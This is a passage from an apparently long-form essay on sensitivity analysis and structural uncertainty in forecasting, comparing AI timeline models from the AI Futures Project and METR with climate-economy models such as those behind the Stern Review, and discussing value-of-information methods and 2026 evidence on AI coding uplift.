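An index calculated from a model's runs cannot show the effect of a mechanism the forecaster left out or an equation they got wrong, just as Kwa's curves could not show the effect of a sharper slowdown. Borgonovo treats both the form of the equations and the values of the inputs as model assumptions, but most sensitivity analyses vary only the values. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that is critical of climate forecasting, uses "structural uncertainty" to mean doubt about which processes to include, which equations describe them and how they interact. According to the essay, this uncertainty is probably greater than uncertainty about the inputs.

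The three-factor example contains a structural assumption that is easy to overlook. T = G × p × k applies the speed-up to the whole gap, as if AI-run research could begin tomorrow. Suppose it can begin only once AI has covered half the gap. The equation then becomes

T = G × p × (1 + k) / 2

Changing the equation while keeping the same input distributions raises the average forecast from 4.5 to 5.25 years and lowers the first-order index of k from 0.29 to 0.08. A forecaster who used only the original equation would still get an index of 0.29, however many times they ran it.

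### Five years between two models

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually detailed account of how much a change of model can matter. With Eli Lifland's inputs set to their medians and superexponential growth in time horizons, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicts one in December 2031. The forecasters divide the difference as follows:

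| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | about 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | about 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. An implicit assumption of the AI 2027 model was that software never gets harder to improve, so if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The model also overestimated the effect of AI systems on research in the years before the milestone. A programming error caused about half of that overestimate, and an optimistic method of interpolating between today's systems and the superhuman coder caused the rest.

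METR's equation for software progress shows how much diminishing returns can matter. Suppose software efficiency has been growing steadily at fivefold per year, a milestone that depends only on software is six years away, and AI doubles research output from now on. If improvements never get harder (β = 0), the milestone arrives in three years. If β is 0.5, growth doubles at first but then falls back towards its old rate, and the milestone arrives in 5.1 years, so the doubling saves about ten months instead of three years.

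About three of the five years therefore come from changes to the equations, including the corrected error, and two from new estimates and projections. The forecasters explicitly attribute only 0.6 years to new measurements, which showed time horizons at 80 percent success growing more slowly than they had expected. They conclude that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

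A sensitivity analysis couldn't have revealed that the AI 2027 model left out the need for computing power in experiments, because the model had no input for it. It might have revealed part of the two-year item. If the forecasters had given the effect of AI on research a wide enough range, some runs would have included speed-ups as small as those in the new model. A wide input range can partly make up for a wrong equation, but only if the modeller suspects something is wrong.

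### Why the order of the changes matters

An account like this usually depends on the order in which the modeller makes the changes. In the three-factor example, start from a forecast of six years (G = 6, p = 1, k = 1) and halve both p and k. The forecast falls to 1.5 years, a reduction of 4.5. The credit for each change is:

| Order | Years credited to p | Years credited to k |
|---|---|---|
| p, then k | 3 | 1.5 |
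| k, then p | 1.5 | 3 |
| Average of both orders | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Each change halves the forecast, but whichever is applied first is credited with twice the reduction because it halves a longer forecast. Averaging over the orders applies the rule behind Shapley effects to the difference between two forecasts instead of to a variance.

Another solution is to report the interaction separately. Borgonovo notes that analysts can split any such difference exactly into individual effects and interactions. Here each halving by itself removes three years, and the interaction adds back 1.5. This is probably clearer, since it doesn't hide the overlap inside two averages.

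The changes between the two AI Futures models probably also interact. Diminishing returns add more time when AI speeds up research a lot, so correcting how the model treats them would have a smaller effect if the speed-up had already been reduced. Checking this for all four changes would mean running 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of old and new parts, and averaging each change's effect over the 24 possible orders of making the changes. The computation is trivial, but somebody would have to write the hybrid versions, and some combinations might not make sense.

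Even the total difference between the models' forecasts depends on which version of the AI 2027 model the forecasters start from. If they had started from the version with exponential growth, which predicted September 2028, they would have had only 3.25 years to explain. They chose the superexponential version because the new model's median inputs also produce superexponential growth.

### Making the equation an input

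A forecaster with two candidate equations can add an input that switches between them. Each run of the simulation draws this input at random, along with the others, and uses the corresponding equation. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) similarly recommends including the scenario as a variable in one analysis instead of analysing each scenario separately.

With equal chances for the two versions of the three-factor example, the first-order indices are:

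| Equation | Mean of T (years) | G | p | k | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up applies to the whole gap | 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.29 | |
| Speed-up applies to the second half | 5.25 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.08 | |
| Switch between the two | 4.9 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The switch has a total-order index of only 0.05, so the choice of equation has little effect on the variance of the date. But it determines whether k is the second most important input or a minor one, which the combined analysis doesn't show. It therefore makes sense to report the indices for each equation too, which the forecaster can estimate by sorting the existing runs by the switch.

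A single parameter can sometimes replace a switch between model structures. The AI 2027 model treated exponential and superexponential growth as separate cases, while the newer model covers both with its doubling difficulty growth factor. This lets the forecaster test values in between.

The forecaster still has to decide how likely each equation is, and data may not help much when the equations differ mainly in what they predict for the future. A switch also covers only the alternatives somebody has thought of. If AI-run research slowed progress because researchers spent their time checking it for mistakes, both versions of the example would be wrong.

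### The dispute over the Stern Review

Climate economists have argued about such choices for much longer than AI forecasters have. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern concluded that strong early action on climate change would cost less than the damage it prevented. William Nordhaus used the same kind of cost-benefit analysis to argue for a slower start.

Much of the argument concerned the discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones. Economists often calculate it as

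discount rate = ρ + η × g

where ρ is the preference for earlier over later welfare, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) lists Stern's values as 0.1 percent for ρ and 1 for η, and those of Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) as 1 percent and 1.5. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the rates are 2.1 and 4 percent. A loss of $1 million a century from now then counts as about $125,000 today at Stern's rate and $20,000 at the other.

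An analyst can vary ρ like any other input, but measurements can't settle how much the welfare of future people should count. The equation that links warming to economic damage is also in dispute. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the choice of equation explains much of the disagreement between teams that use the same model, because little evidence exists to rule out any of the proposed forms.

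Stern's team and its critics defended their results mostly by changing one assumption at a time. In 2010 Saltelli and d'Hombres criticised both sides for this. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* recounts that they also objected to both sides taking highly uncertain numbers, such as discount rates, at face value. When Saltelli and d'Hombres varied the assumptions together, the damage costs ranged so widely that they thought the model could not show whether action was urgent. They thought Nordhaus's case for delay failed for the same reason.

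Stern's team had already answered earlier critics. It pointed out that only one of the 13 chapters in the first half of the review dealt with models of the total cost, and called it misleading and dangerous to base policy mainly on such models. It also argued that the critics' objections didn't overturn the review's basic conclusions, even within formal modelling.

The reply about the 13 chapters seems fair for the review as a whole, but it doesn't make the model's cost estimates more reliable. However, a wide range of costs is not evidence that waiting is safe. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology, which repeats the criticism of Stern and Nordhaus, still finds strong reasons in theory and observation to act on climate change.

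A policy conclusion can also be more stable than the cost estimate behind it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties* calculates the best emissions policy for each possible state of the world, and then how well each policy would do in all the others. Raising the discount rate to Barrage and Nordhaus's values generally made the best policy less strict, but the case for a strict, precautionary path still held. The researchers tested only one alternative rate, and they expect that a high enough rate would weaken the result.

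### Three models with the same inputs

Another way to test structure is to compare models built by different groups. *An input–output sensitivity analysis of climate–economy integrated assessment models* (Tang and Pianosi, 2024) examines three models that banks and investors use to assess climate risk: GCAM, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM and REMIND-MAgPIE. All three take the same "middle of the road" projections of social and economic change as inputs, but they give different paths for carbon capture and the cost of renewable energy under the same climate target.

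Tang and Pianosi selected 13 of the shared inputs, including population, GDP, emissions and growth in several industries. They calculated PAWN indices for every input from the published projections up to 2100, without running the models again, and treated each region in each year as one data point.

GCAM's projections of the amount of carbon captured from fossil fuels depended most on emissions, GDP and population, while no input stood out in MESSAGEix or REMIND. Higher emissions went with more carbon capture in GCAM but with less in the other two models. Land-use change ranked first among the inputs affecting the cost of renewables in all three models, but GDP mattered more in MESSAGEix and REMIND than in GCAM.

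These results show that the same inputs can rank differently in different models, but the indices are hard to interpret as effects. The analysis compares regions and years that differ in many ways, rather than changing one input, such as China's GDP, and recalculating an output, such as its carbon capture. Many of the inputs also rise together over time. Land-use change has a high index for the price of wind turbines, but it is hard to see why it would determine that price, so the index may only reflect coinciding trends. Tang and Pianosi acknowledge that their method doesn't fully explain how the inputs shape the outputs, and that it is difficult to isolate the effect of any one input.

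They suggest that financial institutions choose a model whose relationships match their own beliefs. For example, an institution that expects GDP to drive the cost of renewables would use MESSAGEix or REMIND. This makes the choice more transparent but removes the disagreement between models from the analysis. An institution that is unsure how the economy works would learn more by using all three.

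Even then, the spread between models may understate the uncertainty. In one comparison of 12 climate models, forecasts for English summer rainfall late this century ranged from a 60 percent decrease to a 10 percent increase. Issues in Science and Technology argues that such a range is only a lower bound on the uncertainty, because the models share approximations, algorithms and historical data, and so probably share errors.

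### Does a simpler model give the same answer?

A modeller can also remove parts of a model and see whether its conclusions change. Kwa made an eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model for METR and concludes from it that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". His median for 99 percent automation of AI research is mid-2032. The larger model's median for the Automated Coder is late 2030 with Lifland's inputs. Both dates fall in the early 2030s, although they are for different milestones.

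Kwa left out superexponential growth, the separate treatment of research taste and the possibility of full automation. He also assumed that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others. Most of these choices should delay the milestone, so an early date despite them is evidence that the larger model's forecast doesn't depend entirely on its most aggressive assumptions.

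One simplification works in the opposite direction. Kwa's equation lets research output grow without limit if compute keeps growing while human labour stays constant. Lifland considered that implausible, and the AI Futures Model makes compute and labour slightly harder to substitute for each other. If labour accounts for a quarter of research output at the start, the two equations give:

| Growth in compute, with labour constant | Growth in research output, Kwa's equation | Growth in research output, AI Futures equation |
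|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.6-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 32-fold | 23-fold |
| Million-fold | 32,000-fold | 1,200-fold |

Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to compute changes by only a factor of 10 to 100 during the relevant period, and that the equations give similar results in that range. The equations would be poor substitutes for each other in a forecast of what happens long after full automation.

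The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence for the assumptions the models share. Both measure progress in effective compute, assume that software gets harder to improve as it gets better, and use an S-shaped curve to convert effective compute into automation. Kwa's projection for compute after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model, and he took his input ranges partly from other timeline models. Neither model includes the feedback from the wider economy that Epoch AI's GATE includes. If automation depended mainly on something other than effective compute, such as access to data from real workplaces, both forecasts could be wrong by many years.

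Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress and the link between effective compute and automation as the two key uncertainties. Simplifying the model doesn't test either of them, because both remain in the simple version. He would like to test the model on data from before 2026, but thinks this probably isn't feasible, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

### Adjusting for what the models leave out

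Forecasters who suspect an error but can't write an equation for it can adjust the result by judgment. Lifland did this when he moved the date from late 2030 to mid-2032. He had also done it with the AI 2027 model, which put the superhuman coder in December 2028, while his own median was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He made a smaller allowance for unknown errors in the new model because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

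Omissions can also make a forecast too late. Lifland shortened the model's estimates for the period after the Automated Coder, raising the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent. One reason was that the model omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

A forecaster can include unknown errors in a sensitivity analysis by multiplying the output by an error factor. Suppose the three-factor forecast is equally likely to be twice or half as long as it should be. The corrected forecast is then T multiplied by 0.5 or 2. The error factor has a first-order index of 0.41, and the gap's index falls from 0.39 to 0.17. G, k and p keep their ranking, but together they explain much less of the uncertainty. The size of the error factor is a guess, and a short record of past forecasts, such as Lifland's, gives little basis for choosing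 it.

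## Choosing which assumption to investigate

A forecaster can often learn more about an input, which reduces the variance of the forecast on average. In the three-factor example, learning the gap G would cut the variance from 7.74 to about 4.74 on average, because G's first-order index, the share of variance that learning G is expected to remove, is 0.39. Learning the speed-up factor k would leave 5.49, and learning the pace of progress p would leave 6.05. If all three inputs are equally hard to study, a forecaster who wants a narrower range should start with the gap.

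As with k, the answer could widen the forecast instead. It will if the gap is above 8.2, which has a 22 percent chance.

A narrower range may also be of little use. Someone who must prepare for a milestone within three years doesn't need to know whether it is nine or fourteen years away, yet distant dates like these contribute a lot to the variance. They need to know whether learning an input's value could change what they do.

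### The value of learning before choosing

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning one input before choosing an action. For input X_i, it is

EVPPI_i = E[ max over a of E[U(a) | X_i] ] − max over a of E[U(a)]

where a is an action and U(a) is its payoff. In the first term, the forecaster learns X_i and then picks the action with the highest expected payoff, and the formula averages that payoff over all the values X_i might have. In the second term, the forecaster has to choose without learning anything. The difference is never negative, because the forecaster can always ignore the new information.

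Razavi and colleagues credit several researchers, beginning with Felli and Hazen in 1999, with suggesting the value of information as a sensitivity measure for comparing decisions. Variance reduction is a special case. Suppose the forecaster's only action is to name a date, and the penalty is the squared error. The best date is the mean, and the expected penalty is the variance. The EVPPI of the gap is then 3.00, the same as the variance that learning the gap removes on average. With other payoffs, the two measures can rank the inputs differently.

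### A decision with a three-year deadline

Suppose an action pays 4 if the milestone comes within three years and loses 6 if it doesn't, while doing nothing pays 0. If q is the probability that the milestone comes in time, the expected payoff of acting is

4q − 6(1 − q) = 10q − 6

The action is worth taking only if q is above 0.6. It now stands at 0.36, so the forecaster should do nothing.

Learning k would move the probability to 0.56 if there is a speed-up and to 0.16 if there isn't. Since both are below 0.6, the forecaster would do nothing either way, and the information is worth 0. Learning G or p could change the choice:

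| Input | S for years | S for "within 3 years" | When the forecaster would act | Chance of acting | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.39 | 0.33 | Gap below 4.1 | 26% | 0.43 |
| k | 0.29 | 0.17 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| p | 0.22 | 0.15 | p below 0.66 | 16% | 0.14 |

k has a larger first-order index than p for both outputs, but only p is worth paying to learn. Even switching from years to the yes/no question doesn't correct the ranking, because the index counts every movement in the probability, including movements that stay below 0.6.

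A forecaster can estimate these values from existing Monte Carlo runs, using the same slices as for the first-order index. They calculate 10q − 6 for each slice, replace negative results with zero and average over the slices. With few runs per slice, the estimate tends to be too high, because chance can raise a slice's q above 0.6 but the payoff never falls below zero.

The payoffs can change the ranking too:

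| Gain if in time | Loss if late | Probability needed | EVPPI of G | EVPPI of p | EVPPI of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0 |

When the required probability is 0.4, the assumptions rank in the same order as they do by first-order index. At 0.5, k falls from second place to last. At 0.6, learning k is worth nothing, because no value of k would raise the probability above 0.56.

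Studies rarely reveal an input exactly, so the EVPPI is an upper limit on what a study of that input can be worth. A study that shows only whether the gap is above or below 6 would reduce the variance by 2.25 on average, as much as learning k exactly. But it would raise the probability to 0.59 at most, so the study is worth nothing for the original decision.

### Learning two inputs

An input with an EVPPI of zero can still be valuable in combination with another:

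| Inputs learned | Value |
|---|---|
| G | 0.43 |
| G and p | 0.65 |
| G and k | 0.74 |
| p and k | 0.45 |
| All three | 1.45 |

Once the forecaster knows the gap, learning k adds about 0.32, more than learning p does. With a gap of 5, for example, the probability is 0.4 if k is unknown, 0.7 if there is a speed-up and 0.1 if there isn't, so the choice depends on k.

The forecaster can also investigate the gap first, then decide whether to investigate k. Whatever k is, they should act if the gap is below 2.7 and not act if it is above 5.5. Investigating k is worthwhile only if the gap is between these values, which happens in about a third of cases.

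### Cost and timing

The EVPPI is in the same units as the payoffs, so the forecaster can subtract the cost of a study from it. If learning the gap costs 0.40 and learning p costs 0.05, the net gains are 0.03 and 0.09, so p is the better one to study.

The investigation also has to produce an answer before the decision is made. A forecaster might learn about the pace of progress by watching it for a year, but can't observe how much AI-run research shortens the path until AI runs much of the research. Published models have the same problem. Researchers can study how much of their work AI does today, but they can only extrapolate from earlier data how quickly software improvements get harder when AI does 90 percent of the work. In Kwa's model, that rate is one of the two inputs that delay the milestone most.

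Waiting can also make a measurement harder. In early 2025, METR could get programmers to do half of their tasks without AI, but a year later many of them refused.

### What forecasters want to measure

In his note for METR, Kwa proposes several ways to estimate f, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Researchers could collect transcripts of people working with coding agents and judge how difficult each task was and whether the agent succeeded. They could also run randomised trials or ask employees of AI developers how much AI helps them. To estimate v, the speed of automation, he suggests repeating such studies over time, giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones, or listing what gets automated each year.

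Time horizons can't easily replace this work. METR (2026) says that converting them into a research speed-up would require knowing how long people spend prompting an AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. Measuring those times requires detailed records such as screen recordings.

Researchers call the factor by which AI raises someone's output "uplift". In Kwa's model it equals 1 / (1 − f), so his range for f in January 2026, 0.25 to 0.5, means an uplift of 1.33 to 2. Substituting his equation for f gives

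uplift − 1 = (C × S / E)^v

where C × S is effective compute and E is the level at which AI can do half the tasks. One study of uplift therefore gives an estimate of f, while two studies at different times also give an estimate of v. The second study is probably worth much more than the first, since v has a far greater effect on the date than the starting value of f.

Suppose two studies a year apart find uplifts of 1.6 and then 2.5, and effective compute grows 13-fold over that year, the rate Kwa assumes for January 2026. Then 1/v is 2.8. If the second uplift could be 10 percent too high or too low, 1/v would lie between 2.4 and 3.5, a narrower range than Kwa's 1.5 to 4.2.

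In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he would much rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if somebody had run a good uplift study every six months for the past few years. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had made coding uplift its preferred basis for predicting the Automated Coder, although it still had to rely largely on estimates. In a simple version of the method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

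Changing one estimate at a time gives:

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 30 |

Of the three inputs, the uplift an Automated Coder needs is the hardest to measure in advance, but it has the smallest effect here. This is an advantage over using time horizons, where the forecasters had little idea what length of task to require. The other two inputs can at least be measured now.

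### Evidence from 2026

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, again deciding at random whether they could use AI for each task. The 10 programmers who had taken part before now took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new participants took 4 percent less time (15 percent less to 9 percent more).

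METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for that reason. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made this worse. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone fixed tasks.

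Surveys avoid the problem of refusal but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much AI changed the value of their work and, separately, their speed. The median answer was a factor of 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on the wording, and 3 for speed. The difference makes sense if people use AI for quick extras, such as an interactive dashboard, that they would otherwise have skipped. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

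Kwa (2026) tried to infer uplift from output instead. The AI developer Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, and AI helps only with code, a standard economic model gives

uplift = 8^β

or 2.83 for β = 0.5. Kwa then varied how easily code can substitute for other research work. Over a wide range of assumptions, the uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91.

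The uplift estimate's robustness to substitution is partly luck, since the effect of substitution nearly cancels out when output grows about 7.4-fold. The estimate is still sensitive to β, which Kwa kept at 0.5 while acknowledging that a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift is 2 if β is one third and 4.3 if β is 0.7. Anthropic could therefore learn more by finding out how its researchers used to spend their time than by studying substitution.

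AI may also make code longer without making it more useful. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines, though the estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code has grown only 4.4-fold, and a more detailed version of Kwa's model gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. This estimate is for researchers' own output. Overall progress speeds up less because it also depends on computing power.

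Converting each result into f with Kwa's formula shows how far apart they are:

| Evidence | Uplift | Implied f |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat trial, new participants | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Repeat trial, returning participants | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Survey of technical workers, value of work | 1.4 to 2 | 0.29 to 0.5 |
| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic researchers | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's survey of its own staff | 4 | 0.75 |

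The conversion is rough because the studies cover different people, kinds of work and months. The studies don't narrow Kwa's range of 0.25 to 0.5, and taken at face value they would widen it. Timing explains some of the difference. If f was 0.5 in January and automation advanced at a rate in the middle of Kwa's range, uplift would have reached about 2.4 by mid-May, close to his estimate for Anthropic.

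The evidence on growth is no more precise. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because the newer model was unusually capable for its date. But the first survey covered heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and reported a median, while the second reported a geometric mean. The project argues that a constant tendency to exaggerate wouldn't affect the doubling time much. That holds if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, but an uplift of 1.25 is so close to 1 that other small errors can change the doubling time a lot. For example, if the first figure had been 1.5, the doubling time would have been 2.7 months rather than about two.

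METR's respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, which means the gain above 1 doubled about every seven months. They expected a multiplier of 2.5 in March 2027, which implies a much slower doubling time of 20 months. They gave the 2025 figure from memory, and METR's trial that spring measured a slowdown, though among a different group of people. METR wants to survey the same respondents again to compare their forecast for 2027 with what they report then.
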